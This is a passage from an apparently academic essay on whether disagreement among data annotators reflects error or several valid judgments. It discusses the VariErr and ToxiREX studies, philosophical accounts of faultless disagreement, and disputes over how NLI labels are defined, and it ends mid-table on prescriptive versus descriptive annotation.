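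At least a month later, each annotator saw every explanation for an item, including their own, with no names attached, and judged whether it made sense for its label. The four annotators each judged 1,933 label-explanation pairs, giving 7,732 judgments. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label on an item as an error if nobody who chose it still endorses their own explanation for it. They also report a separate peer check, which a pair passes if at least two of the other three annotators accept it.

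| | Before review | Endorsed by own author | Endorsed by peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-explanation pairs | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Different labels, summed over items | 878 | 749 | 642 |
| Average labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Annotators' judgments of their own explanations removed 129 of the 878 labels, about 15%. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also describe 37.6% of items, or 188, as "self-identified as errors". Because 129 labels can affect at most 129 items, that figure must include items on which an annotator rejected an explanation but the label survived. If only removed labels count as errors, at most 26% of items contained one.

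The rise in agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing labels that few people accept raises agreement even if some of those labels were good. The 749 labels that remained are more informative. Each item can have at most three labels, so at least 125 of the 500 items must have kept two or more labels that the annotators who gave them still endorsed.

One item shows how the two checks can conflict. Its premise is that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprint, because marginal costs are very low, and its hypothesis is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5."

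| Label | Explanation, in brief | Own author's verdict | Peers who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Five dollars for a piece of newspaper | Rejected | 0 of 3 |
| Neutral | The premise says only how low the price can be | Accepted | 3 of 3 |
| Neutral | The premise doesn't give the maximum price | Accepted | 3 of 3 |
| Contradiction | It says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Rejected | 2 of 3 |

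Entailment was plainly a mistake, perhaps from confusing cents with dollars. Contradiction counts as an error by the judgment of the annotator who chose it, but as valid by the peers' judgment. That annotator seems to have been right to reject the explanation, since a price that can be as low as 5 cents may also be much higher. But a reader could defend the label on other grounds, because NLI doesn't require certainty. Five dollars is about a hundred times the lowest price, and a newspaper probably wouldn't charge that much if each copy costs very little to produce. VariErr's procedure tests a label through the explanations annotators wrote, so a poor explanation can make a defensible label look like an error.

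In other cases, the explanation makes the mistake obvious. In one item, the premise is that some people in Asia made little effort to convert the local inhabitants, despite the Jesuits' presence, and the hypothesis is that this presence helped to convert them. One annotator labelled this item both contradiction and entailment. Their explanation for entailment was that both sentences suggest "that the speaker does not understand", which has nothing to do with the item. Everyone rejected this explanation, including the annotator who wrote it. Without the explanation, the entailment label might have been taken for an unusual reading.

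Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked VariErr's 878 labels by how few of ChaosNLI's hundred annotators had chosen them. Of the 100 least popular, 35 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random hundred. At least 54 of the other 65 were valid labels on items with more than one valid label. An unpopular label is therefore more likely than usual to be a mistake, but most of those in this sample had an annotator who still stood by them. Ranking labels by how few of the other three annotators supported them worked somewhat better, with 47 errors in the top hundred.

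### What rejecting one's own label shows

An annotator who rejects their own explanation may have noticed a mistake, but they may also have been influenced by the other explanations on the screen. Weber-Genzel and colleagues reduced the social pressure by hiding names and having people work independently. After a month, annotators might not recognise their own explanations, so they had less reason to defend them out of pride. But someone who sees three explanations for neutral and one for contradiction can guess what the others think, even without names. Researchers could measure this effect by showing some annotators only their own explanations and checking whether they reject fewer of them, a comparison that VariErr does not include.

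Annotators can also discover a mistake by reading other people's reasons. For example, an annotator who reads that the premise gives only a minimum price may realise that they had taken it for the usual price. Changing a judgment for that reason is better evidence that the first judgment was a mistake than changing it to match the majority, but the recorded judgment is the same in both cases.

The definition of error also counts "I don't know" against an explanation, which is endorsed only if its author answers "yes". If only one person chose a label and later becomes unsure, the label is classed as an error, although uncertainty is a reasonable response to an ambiguous sentence.

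Errors can also survive if the people who made them keep defending them. Writers or their peers rejected 153 explanations for the label "neutral", but the writers still approved 92 of them. In each of those cases, either the writer missed a mistake or the peers missed a good reason.

Neutral may be easier to defend than the other labels, because an annotator can nearly always point to something the premise leaves out. When annotators judged their own explanations, 6% of the neutral labels were removed, compared with 20% of the entailment labels and 25% of the contradiction labels. Neutral is often correct, but a procedure that rewards presentable explanations could favour it even when ordinary readers would draw the inference.

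Four annotators can show that at least one of them will defend a label with a reason, and sometimes that the annotator who gave it no longer accepts it. But an answer isn't necessarily wrong because none of them gave it. If one reader in five would give a particular valid answer, the chance that none of four randomly chosen people gives it is 0.8⁴, or 41%. These four also had similar training, so they were more likely to overlook the same readings.

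### One truth or several

The framework in Chew and colleagues' work on labelling as measurement addresses a broader question, which is whether disagreement in a dataset looks like error around a shared answer or like a set of stable personal answers. Their first model, in simplified form, is:

label = item's true value + item difficulty + annotator's tendency + momentary noise

The model treats the sum as a position on a hidden scale and converts it into the probability of a correct label. Chew and colleagues illustrate the three sources of error with fact-checking. Everyone may struggle with a claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression. An annotator without medical knowledge may consistently misjudge a claim about vitamin D. An annotator who knows that Venus is closer than Earth to the Sun may still mark that claim false when momentarily distracted.

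The second model gives each annotator their own true value for each item:

annotator's true value = shared value + that annotator's own interpretation

For example, two people may disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, and each may give the same answer when asked again later. Under the first model, at least one of them is wrong. Under the second, both labels can correctly report what each person thinks. A person can still make a mistake by giving a label that doesn't match their own view.

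To choose between the models, Chew and colleagues estimate how much people's approval of each other's explanations varies with the item, the writer, the judge, and the particular pairing of writer and judge. If everyone is looking for the same answer, approval should vary mostly with the item, because some items are hard for everybody. If people have their own truths, approval should vary much more with the writer and the pairing than with the item, because people who interpret sentences alike should approve each other's explanations.

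In VariErr, the average chance of approval was about 90%. The last column below shows each estimated variance as the range of approval rates within one standard deviation of that average.

| Source of variation | Variance | Range of approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 | 76% to 97% |
| Item | 0.94 | 78% to 96% |
| Pairing of writer and judge | 0.23 | 86% to 94% |
| Writer | 0.02 | 89% to 92% |

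Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr fits the model of individual truths better, but these numbers don't match their own description of that model. The variance between items is about four times the variance between pairings, and writers hardly differ. The only larger source of variance is the judge, and a judge can be stricter without reading the sentences differently. There were only four judges, so all these estimates except the one for items are very imprecise. The results fit a mixture of hard items and strict judges at least as well as they fit several truths.

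Chew and colleagues cite a second result, which treats an explanation as an error if the annotator who wrote it later rejected it. The chance of rejection varied little between items but greatly between annotators, from about 2% for someone one standard deviation below the average to about 21% for someone one standard deviation above. This may mean that annotators hold stable personal standards, as Chew and colleagues suggest, but it may also mean that some people are more willing than others to admit a mistake.

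Momentary noise should be estimated by having the same person label the same item more than once, but VariErr's annotators labelled each item only once. Chew and colleagues instead scored each label twice, first ignoring its explanation and then considering it, and treated the scores as two trials. Their noise estimate therefore partly reflects the difference between the scoring rules. For example, a label that departs from the consensus counts as an error when its explanation is ignored, but not when the explanation is considered and makes no sense.

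### Asking the same person again

Asking annotators to label the same items again is the more direct way to distinguish a stable view from a slip, but researchers rarely do it. Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 papers that did, more than half of them about machine translation. Fifteen didn't give enough information to work out the time between labels, and most of the rest repeated items within the same session, when people may remember their first answer. None suggested that inconsistent answers could be informative in their own right.

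Abercrombie and colleagues proposed using repeat labels to explain disagreement. If people disagree with each other but give the same answers when asked again, they probably have different perspectives. If they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the work is poor. The table gives the share of their 50 disputed inference items in each group.

| | People often disagree with each other | People mostly agree with each other |
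|---|---|---|
| People mostly repeat their own labels | Different perspectives: 20% | Straightforward item: 28% |
| People often change their own labels | Ambiguity, difficulty or poor work: 48% | Shared errors or changed values: 4% |

The scheme failed its first test, in which two researchers trained in language technology read the items from all four tasks and classed each as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. These classes had no significant relation to how often annotators agreed with each other or with themselves. The researchers also struggled to agree on the classes, with a kappa of 0.47 for inference and only 0.02 for deciding whether a word refers to something. It isn't clear whether the scheme is wrong or the researchers couldn't recognise the causes by reading the items.

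Even a reliable scheme would not settle whether a judgment is valid, because repeat labels can show that an annotator meant the label they gave, but not that they had a good reason for it.

People can also disagree with others while remaining consistent themselves. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. They agreed little on similarity of meaning (alpha of 0.33), but when they rated the same pair again after a substantial delay, their ratings never moved by more than one point. Staying within one point is a lenient standard on a five-point scale, and two people who differ by one point would also meet it. Still, the result suggests that the low agreement was not mostly due to careless clicking.

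When an expert labels the same text twice, the changes can have a pattern too. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment does in the story, then repeat the work months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but often chose different labels. The sequence of labels was similar both times but started one step apart, which random slips would be unlikely to produce. Because the study had only one expert, it shows only that such changes can happen.

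The best interval between the two rounds is hard to choose. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which people became less consistent as the interval grew. After a short interval, annotators may simply remember their first label, but a longer one gives them time to change their minds. One person interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* said that as you label data, "your understanding of the construct will change". If so, the second label may be better than the first. Repeating items also takes time and money, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites Krippendorff's warning that repetition can make annotators more careless as they tire.

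### When annotators explain their own disagreements

Researchers can also show annotators where they differ and ask what kind of difference it is. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) did this in *ToxiREX* with comments from Reddit. Three people read each comment in its thread, decided whether it might be toxic, and described its main harmful implication by answering a series of questions. Agreement looked poor, with a kappa for the English comments of 0.35 on whether a comment was toxic and 0.06 on what type of claim it implied.

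The English annotators, who were experts, then reviewed 47 comments that they had agreed had a toxic implication, this time seeing each other's answers. They first corrected what they now considered errors, then sorted the remaining differences into three kinds. Some answers were compatible, meaning that everyone accepted all of them as correct at once. Others came from different but valid interpretations of the comment. They could not resolve the rest. The table shows three of the questions, and a comment with several kinds of difference appears in the rightmost column that applies.

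| Question about the implication | Same answer | Error | Compatible | Different valid interpretations | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What type of claim is it? | 38% | 11% | 23% | 15% | 13% |
| Is it positive or negative? | 55% | 21% | 2% | 6% | 15% |
| What time does it refer to? | 34% | 4% | 38% | 19% | 4% |

The causes of disagreement differed sharply between questions, though the same people annotated the same comments. Errors were the most common cause of disagreement about whether an implication was positive or negative, but they were rare in disagreements about time, where most of the answers were compatible. Neither a dataset's overall rate of disagreement nor a single rule for how many dissenting votes to ignore reflects these differences.

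One comment about an earthquake in Turkey blamed President Erdoğan for abandoning secularism. One annotator recorded harm to Muslim Turks as the main implication, while the others recorded bad behaviour by Erdoğan or his government. The comment contains both ideas, and the annotators disagreed mainly because the form asked them to choose one.

The sample is small, 47 of 499 English comments, and Schouten and colleagues chose it because the annotators had already agreed on the earlier questions. The annotators settled some classifications by discussion and weren't anonymous, as they were in VariErr, so politeness may have made them more willing to call each other's answers valid. The compatible answers also resemble Palomaki and colleagues' fungi example, in which "causes" and "associated with" can both be true. Accepting that a comment both insults a president and describes harm to his people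 doesn't commit an annotator to accepting that the same hypothesis both follows from its premise and doesn't.

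## Can two opposing labels both be correct?

Philosophers call a disagreement faultless if one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) gives the example of Olivia, who thinks that Matisse was a better artist than Picasso, and Felicity, who thinks that Picasso was better. Both know the two artists' work well and have thought carefully about the question, and neither seems to have any reason to change her mind. If such disagreements are possible, two annotators who give opposing labels to the same item might both be correct.

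People can still make mistakes about matters of taste. In another of Kölbel's examples, Bob thinks Grace Kelly was prettier than Mai Zetterling, and Paul thinks she wasn't. If Bob has forgotten what Zetterling looked like, he might realize from a photograph that he was wrong. So even if a question permits faultless disagreement, some answers to it can be mistaken.

### A proof that someone must be wrong

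Kölbel sets out a short argument that faultless disagreement is impossible. Suppose that A believes a claim and B believes its negation.

1. If the claim is true, B believes something that is not true.
2. If the claim is not true, A believes something that is not true.
3. It is a mistake to believe something that is not true.
4. Therefore, either A or B has made a mistake.

The argument also applies to the parachute pair. The fifty annotators who chose neutral are wrong if the hypothesis follows from the premise, and the fifty who chose entailment are wrong if it doesn't.

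Expressivists try to avoid the conclusion by denying that "Matisse is better" is true or false. In their view, it expresses a liking, as a cheer does. Kölbel replies that anyone who still thinks A and B disagree can restate the third step without mentioning truth: if Matisse is not better, it is a mistake to believe that he is. The philosopher Crispin Wright tried changing the logic instead, so that we can deny that A and B are both free of error without concluding that one of them has erred. Kölbel points out that this still rules out faultless disagreement.

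Three better-known responses remain. Contextualists say that A and B are talking about different claims. Relativists say that one claim can be true for A and false for B. Realists accept the proof and try to explain why neither person seems at fault.

### Contextualism: two people, two claims

If John says "I'm a doctor" and Mary says "I'm not a doctor", both can be right, because they are talking about different people. Contextualists think "This chili is tasty" works in a similar way. When John says it, he means roughly that the chili tastes good to him, and when Mary denies it, she means it doesn't taste good to her. On this view, the proof doesn't apply because Mary isn't denying the claim John made.

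Lasersohn (2005), in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, objects that this removes the disagreement. "No, I'm not a doctor" would be a strange reply to John, but "No, it's not tasty" is a normal one. MacFarlane (2014), in *Assessment Sensitivity*, makes a similar point about the word "local". If someone in Anchorage calls a bar local, a person in Savannah can't sensibly answer, "I disagree, though it may be local to you." But "I disagree, though it may be tasty to you" makes sense.

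Changes of mind are also a problem for contextualists. Kölbel imagines believing on Monday that Matisse is better, looking at more paintings on Tuesday, and deciding by Wednesday that Matisse isn't better. On Wednesday it seems right for him to say that his Monday belief was false, even though he did prefer Matisse on Monday. If "Matisse is better" just meant "I prefer Matisse", that belief would have been true.

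A contextualist could say instead that the claim concerns a whole group, such as everyone present or people in general. John and Mary would then contradict each other, but about what the group finds fun, which isn't what they are disputing. As Lasersohn says, if Mary has been on a roller coaster and hated it, John won't convince her that it was fun by showing her a survey. John can also say "This is fun!" while he enjoys cataloguing his paper clip collection, even if he knows that nobody else would agree.

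Zakkou's book *Faultless Disagreement* (2019) defends contextualism by separating what people say from what they convey. When Hannah says that licorice is tasty and Sarah says that it isn't, each says something true about her own taste. Each also conveys that her own standard of taste is superior, and these claims of superiority conflict. This explains why "No" is a natural reply, but it limits the sense in which the two are faultless. If both really mean that their own standard is superior, the proof applies to those claims, unless superiority also depends on who is speaking. *Varieties of disagreement and predicates of taste* defends contextualism differently, arguing that its opponents use too narrow an idea of disagreement. MacFarlane agrees that there is more than one kind of disagreement. On his account, someone who likes licorice and someone who hates it disagree in the sense that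 neither could adopt the other's attitude without giving up their own.

Contextualism is easier to defend for labels than for conversation. Its critics rely on how people answer each other, but annotators usually work alone and only tick boxes, so what a tick means depends largely on the question. If a form asks "Do you find this comment offensive?", one person's yes and another's no can both be correct, just as John can truthfully say "I am a doctor" while Mary truthfully says "I am not a doctor". If the form asks "Is this comment offensive?", it is again unclear whether both answers can be correct.

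Contextualism also fits cases where annotators interpret the same sentence differently. People who interpret "next December" differently are judging different claims, and each group can be right about the claim it is judging.

### Relativism: one claim, two truth values

Lasersohn wants to keep both intuitions, that John and Mary contradict each other and that each is in some sense right. He starts from a standard theory in which the content of a sentence is the set of times and possible worlds at which it is true. "It is raining", for example, can be true at noon and false an hour later without changing its meaning. Lasersohn adds a person to the time and the world:

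- "This is fun" is true at (now, the actual world, John).
- "This is fun" is false at (now, the actual world, Mary).

"This is fun" and "This is not fun" contradict each other, because no combination of time, world and person makes both true. But John's sentence and Mary's are each true relative to the person who said it.

Kölbel accepts a similar view and uses it to revise the third step of the proof: it is a mistake to believe something that is not true *from one's own perspective*. The conclusion no longer follows, because A's belief can be true from A's perspective and B's from B's. Some questions still have the same correct answer from every perspective. If a room contains 25 chairs, it is incorrect from anyone's perspective to believe that it doesn't.

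MacFarlane goes further and makes a claim's truth depend on the person assessing it, who may not be the person who made it. Suppose Yum says licorice is tasty and later comes to dislike it. On MacFarlane's view, Yum should withdraw the earlier statement as wrong, although it matched Yum's tastes at the time. A relativist who ties truth to the speaker's tastes at the time of speaking would say the statement was right and Yum need not withdraw it.

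In *Relative Correctness*, Marques adapts a challenge from the philosopher Gareth Evans to argue that no one can make sense of a practice like this. Roughly, if a statement can be right from one viewpoint and wrong from another, it isn't clear what an honest speaker should aim at. MacFarlane answers with two rules. Speakers should assert only what is true from their present viewpoint, and should withdraw an earlier statement if it is untrue from the viewpoint they have now. The rules are clear enough to follow, but Marques doubts that speakers are obliged to follow them.

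*Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* raises another objection, that the disagreements relativists describe never give either side a reason to reconsider. Disagreement normally does so at least sometimes; if two people count the chairs in a room and get different totals, both should count again. Relativists can accept that disagreements about taste give no such reason. As Kölbel notes, we don't assume that a disagreement about whether sardines are tasty calls for further investigation.

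Judgments about inference seem different from judgments about taste. VariErr's annotators sometimes rejected their own explanations on review. Some may have changed their minds just because they read the item again, but they evidently didn't treat their first reaction as final. People also talk about the two subjects differently. MacFarlane points out that it would be odd to say, "I'm not sure whether espresso is tasty, but I hate how it tastes," but it isn't odd to say, "I would draw that inference, but I'm not sure it follows." A reader's own response settles questions of taste in a way that it doesn't settle questions of inference, so relativism about taste gives little support to relativism about NLI labels.

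Labels such as "funny" are closer to "tasty" than labels such as "toxic", which also involve moral judgment. Lasersohn deliberately leaves open whether words like "good" and "beautiful" work the same way as "fun". Designers also can't check their labels for taste words to settle whether opposing labels can both be correct. Davies (2021), in *Faultless Disagreement Contextualism*, rejects the common assumption that faultless disagreement requires a special kind of word.

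### Realism: reasonable but wrong

Realists think either Olivia or Felicity is wrong, even if nobody can find out which. Kölbel objects that this doesn't explain why people treat questions of taste differently from questions such as how many people are in a room.

More moderate realists answer that a person can be blameless and still have a false belief. In MacFarlane's example, two people disagree about the age of the earth because one has misleading evidence. Both may have good grounds for their beliefs, although at most one is right. *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement* (Hu, 2020) defends the view that at least some faultless disagreements involve a false belief but no breach of the rules for forming beliefs. *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism* (Schafer, 2011) also argues that faultless disagreements about taste are compatible with realism.

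The example of the earth's age doesn't cover a harder case, where people have all the relevant evidence and reason about it flawlessly. Kölbel asks how they could go wrong. If the evidence didn't settle the question, they should have formed no opinion. This objection is awkward for a realist about NLI, because both annotators read the same two sentences. The realist can reply that the annotators' background knowledge differs, and that one of them was misled by it or lacked something relevant.

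MacFarlane has a further objection to realism about taste. If other people report seeing green where you see red, you wonder about the lighting or your eyesight. But people go on calling food tasty because they like it, even though they know others don't. If tastiness were an objective property, this would be a very unreliable way to detect it. MacFarlane considers the reply that people are overconfident, and cites a study in which students in the bottom quarter on a grammar test placed themselves, on average, at the sixtieth percentile. He finds it hard to believe that nearly everyone is so bad at recognising tasty food, given that people learn the word from foods they enjoy.

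Under realism, each label is still a true value plus an error. A realist can also allow a range of acceptable labels, in the sense Palomaki and colleagues proposed, if a requester decides that a well-reasoned answer is good enough. Defending such a range therefore doesn't require showing that two opposing labels are both true.

### Borderline cases

Words with no clear boundary raise a different problem from taste. In the stadium item, annotators disagreed about whether forty thousand people is "many". Suppose everyone compares the stadium with others and finds it a borderline case.

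Supervaluationists say that the meaning of a vague word allows several precise cut-offs. A statement is true if it is true on every permitted cut-off, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. In *Restricted Quantification over Tastes*, Sassoon bases her analysis of "tasty" on this idea, which she takes from the linguist Hans Kamp. If any cut-off for "many" between 30,000 and 50,000 fits the way people use the word for stadiums, then a stadium for 60,000 definitely holds many people and one for 10,000 definitely doesn't. For a stadium that holds 40,000, neither answer is true.

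One objection is that supervaluationists count "Either the stadium holds many people or it doesn't" as true, because it is true wherever we put the cut-off, yet say that neither half is true on its own. They reply that we should expect this if any precise cut-off would put the stadium on one side or the other, but the meaning of "many" doesn't determine where the cut-off must go.

Supervaluationism gives only limited support to the idea that both labels are correct. If neither label is true, and it is a mistake to believe something that isn't true, then both annotators are mistaken. A more generous view is that both labels are permissible, since each fits a permitted cut-off. Barker (2013), in *Negotiating Taste*, suggests that such statements can also help set the standard. Someone who calls a stadium for 40,000 small may be proposing where to draw the line, and two people can make different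 proposals without either misusing the word.

Neutral does not fit a borderline case well, even though the premise leaves the answer open. The label normally means that the premise lacks some information, but no further fact about this stadium would settle whether 40,000 is "many". None of the five original annotators chose neutral.

Epistemicists, such as the philosopher Timothy Williamson, say that there is a sharp cut-off but that nobody can know where it is. On this view, there is an exact number of people at which a stadium starts to hold many. Williamson argues, roughly, that we can't know the number because slightly different habits of speech would have moved the boundary without our noticing, so anyone who picked the right number would have been guessing luckily rather than knowing it.

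Many people find it hard to believe that one extra seat could make the difference. Epistemicists reply that we are bad at seeing how a word's many uses fix its meaning, and that their view lets us keep ordinary logic, in which every statement is true or false. On their view, the proof that someone must be wrong still applies.

If epistemicism is true, the stadium item has one correct label, but no labelling procedure could reveal it. If sixty of a hundred annotators say that the stadium holds many people, we learn how they use the word "many", but the majority could still be wrong. Experts would have no better way to find out.

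Williamson's account doesn't transfer easily to taste. As Lasersohn explains, it depends on our inability to know where the boundaries lie, whereas someone who has tried the chili can speak with authority about whether it is tasty.

### The same evidence, different conclusions

Most annotators took Sir James's nod to mean that he thought the matter absurd, but many left the question open. They may all have understood the words the same way and differed over how much a nod proves. Philosophers disagree about whether such differences can be rational. Defenders of Uniqueness say that for any body of evidence and any claim, there is only one rational attitude, while permissivists say there can be several.

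In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) defends permissivism with an example from the philosopher Gideon Rosen. Palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, but it doesn't seem that only one camp can be rational. Alvin Goldman has pointed out that two people rarely share all their evidence, which could explain such disagreements without permissivism. Schoenfield answers that the relevant evidence is mostly in books and papers that all palaeontologists can read. If we also counted the rest of their life experience, we could no longer say that a palaeontologist has more evidence about dinosaurs than a philosopher, because the philosopher may have visited more grocery stores.

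Schoenfield also argues that Uniqueness requires implausible precision. If you keep seeing ravens and all of them are black, it eventually becomes rational to believe that all ravens are black. If Uniqueness is true, there must be an exact number at which this happens, but no general principle of reasoning seems to determine it. An epistemicist might answer that the number exists but we don't know it, as with the cutoff for "many". Thomas Kelly, another permissivist, argues that people can reasonably differ in how much they care about gaining true beliefs compared with avoiding false ones, and so in how much evidence they need before they believe something.

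Roger White, whose 2005 work began much of the current debate, argues for Uniqueness with a thought experiment that Schoenfield recounts. Suppose the evidence permits you to believe either a claim or its negation. You can study the evidence or take a randomly chosen pill that will give you one of the two beliefs. If both beliefs are equally rational, taking the pill seems as good a way to reach the truth as studying the evidence, which is absurd.

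*Extreme Permissivism Revisited* (Tokhadze, 2022) reports that White has also relied on the principle that evidence supports a hypothesis for everyone or for no one. Since evidence can't support both a claim and its negation, it seems unable to make both beliefs rational. The paper offers an improved argument of the same kind.

Schoenfield replies that people weigh evidence by different standards, and that more than one set can be reasonable. No single set supports both a claim and its negation. People trust their own standards to lead them to the truth, so they have a reason to refuse the pill, which might give them a belief that conflicts with those standards. Nobody can justify their most basic standards without relying on them, but Schoenfield points out that this is also true of people who accept Uniqueness.

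The reply explains why a person with their own standards would refuse the pill. Schoenfield allows that studying the evidence and taking the pill may look equally good from a neutral standpoint. A researcher who collects labels without judging the items is in a similar position. If an item permits two conclusions, the researcher has no neutral reason to prefer the majority's.

Tokhadze argues against extreme permissivism, the view that evidence can permit both belief and disbelief. Most of the annotators who judged Sir James's nod chose entailment or neutral. Those who chose entailment believed that he thought it absurd, those who chose neutral suspended judgment, and the two who chose contradiction disbelieved that he thought so. Accepting both entailment and neutral as reasonable doesn't require extreme permissivism, but defending both entailment and contradiction as rational responses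 to the same evidence does.

A small calculation shows how careful reasoners could reach different labels. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds a person started with:

new odds = starting odds × strength of the evidence

Suppose a nod is four times as likely from someone who agrees as from someone who doesn't. Rosa starts with odds of 3 to 1 that Sir James agrees, and his nod raises them to 12 to 1, or about 92%. Tom starts with even odds, and the nod raises them to 4 to 1, or 80%. If "very probably true" means at least 90%, Rosa should choose entailment and Tom should choose neutral, and neither has miscalculated. Kölbel gives a similar example, in which two people share all their evidence but still correctly reach different conclusions about whether Brazil will probably win the World Cup, because they started with different probabilities.

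Whether Rosa and Tom are both rational depends on whether both starting points are rational. A permissivist can say that they are. A defender of Uniqueness can reply, using Goldman's point, that Rosa and Tom have different evidence because they have met different people and seen different nods. This explanation fits annotators better than palaeontologists, because annotators have to rely on everyday experience that nobody has written down or shared. Disagreement over a probable inference is therefore weak evidence for permissivism.

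Permissivism, if true, has a stronger consequence for NLI than for palaeontology. Two palaeontologists can rationally disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, but there is still a fact about it, so at most one of them is right. An NLI label records whether the premise makes the hypothesis very probable, not what Sir James really thinks. If that probability depends on a person's standards for weighing evidence, "it follows" could be true by Rosa's standards and false by Tom's, and permissivism about evidence would lead to contextualism or relativism about the label. Stephenson's *A Parallel Account of Epistemic Modals and Predicates of Personal Taste* makes a related argument that words such as "might" and "must" depend on whose knowledge is relevant, much as "tasty" depends on whose taste is.

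Schoenfield suggested in a later talk, *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, that on some views the dispute is close to merely verbal. It still makes at least one practical difference for labelling. If Uniqueness is true, it makes sense to look for the annotator who judged the evidence correctly, but if several standards are reasonable, there may be no such person.

### Which account fits which disagreement

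The philosophical accounts in these debates can be matched to the main kinds of labelling disagreement, although the philosophers were not writing about annotation. The last column of the table shows what someone could mean by calling both labels correct.

| Kind of disagreement | Example | Accounts that fit | What "both are correct" could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different readings | "Next December" | Contextualism | Each label is true of a different claim |
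| Borderline words | Whether 40,000 is "many" | Supervaluationism | The word's meaning permits both labels, though neither is determinately true |
| | | Epistemicism | Nothing: one label is wrong, but nobody can know which |
| Different weighing of evidence | Sir James's nod | Permissivism | Both annotators judged the same evidence rationally |
| | | Uniqueness | Both judged rationally, but from different background knowledge |
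| Taste or value | Whether a joke is funny | Contextualism or relativism | Each label is true by that annotator's standard |
| | | Realism | Both annotators are blameless, but at most one is right |

It is easiest to accept that two opposing labels are both correct when readers interpret the text differently, because this is compatible with the idea that truth is absolute. Once we state the two claims in full, each has one answer. The parachute pair may partly be such a case, if readers take "falling to safety" in different ways. It may also depend partly on a borderline question, such as how much danger there has to be before someone can fall "to safety".

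Annotators who apply different thresholds for "very probably" disagree in the same way as annotators who differ over a borderline word. They may agree completely about the evidence but interpret a vague phrase in the task definition differently.

*Faultless Moral Disagreement* rejects the common assumption that if a question is about values, every answer to it is right. It argues that moral realists can accept faultless moral disagreement if "faultless" describes how people reached their beliefs. Two annotators could then both judge a comment responsibly, even though one of them is wrong about whether it is harmful.

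The working definition of NLI is an exception, because under it "follows" and "doesn't follow" can't both be correct. If "follows" means that readers typically infer the hypothesis, then the label is a claim about readers, and a survey can settle it. Lasersohn rejected this kind of account for "fun", because Mary can't learn from a survey that she enjoyed the ride. But the organisers of a labelling task can decide what their labels mean, so the only doubt left under this definition comes from the vagueness of "typically".

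Without such a definition, we can't tell which account is right by counting labels. *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* notes that philosophers have used cases such as a dispute over whether aubergines are tasty as evidence both for and against contextualism, relativism and realism. An even split between labels is likewise compatible with every row of the table. Better data can narrow the choice. For example, if a disagreement disappears when researchers rewrite an ambiguous sentence, the annotators had probably read it in different ways. But Uniqueness and permissivism are views about what people ought to conclude from their evidence, and a survey records only what they do conclude. Supervaluationists and epistemicists can agree about every label that anyone gives to the stadium item and still disagree about whether the item has a correct label.

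## Who decides which judgments count?

The organisers of a labelling task decide what its labels mean and whom to ask. In NLI, researchers began arguing about what the labels should mean as soon as the task existed.

### The dispute over the inference task

In 2005, Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch asked for a stricter definition of textual inference. As Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount, they wanted the organisers to limit how much world knowledge annotators could use, and to separate what a sentence entails from what it only suggests. Manning replied in 2006 that people should be able to do the task naturally, without training. On this view, programs should learn the inferences that people make in practice, including those that a sentence only suggests.

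The original guidelines left room for both complaints. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, quotes their rule that a hypothesis "must be fully entailed by the text" in principle, which they then relax for inferences that are very probable but not certain. One item from a later round pairs the premise that Boris Becker is a former professional tennis player for Germany with the hypothesis that he is a Wimbledon champion. The official label is "not entailed". Tennis fans know the hypothesis is true, so the label is right only if annotators must set that knowledge aside. The working definition allows "common background knowledge" but leaves unclear whether that includes Becker's career.

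A stricter definition would remove some disagreements. In the papyrus item, "some" suggests "not all", and annotators split between neutral and contradiction. A designer who followed Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch could record separately that the premise leaves the hypothesis open and that it suggests the hypothesis is false. The two groups of annotators would then have no reason to disagree. But a program trained only on the first fact would not learn what many readers take from the premise, which is what Manning wanted programs to learn.

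Both sides preferred the word "inference" to "entailment", and Poliak would rename the task accordingly. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski say the remaining choice is between a precise task that may be impractical and a natural one that may be ill-defined. Most large datasets since then have followed Manning. Poliak recommends testing programs on collections that each target one feature of language. FraCaS, an early model for this approach, has about 350 examples that linguists wrote in the 1990s and sorted into nine classes, such as plurals and comparatives.

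Pavlick and Kwiatkowski side with Manning and avoid saying which inferences people *should* make. They still had to decide whose inferences to study. They accepted only annotators in five mainly English-speaking countries who had completed at least 100 earlier tasks with an approval rate of 98% or more. These requirements are sensible, but the people who met them are not a random sample of readers.

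### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, the designer asks people for their own judgments, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, the designer writes a rule and asks people to apply it, whether or not they agree with it. A researcher studying beliefs about hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a company training a program to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

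If two people apply the same rule and reach different answers, either somebody misapplied it or the rule is unclear, and the designer should find out which. Two people reporting their own views may disagree simply because their views differ, although one of them may also have made a mistake.

To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and asked every group to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

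| Group | Question | Further instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Ignore what others might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
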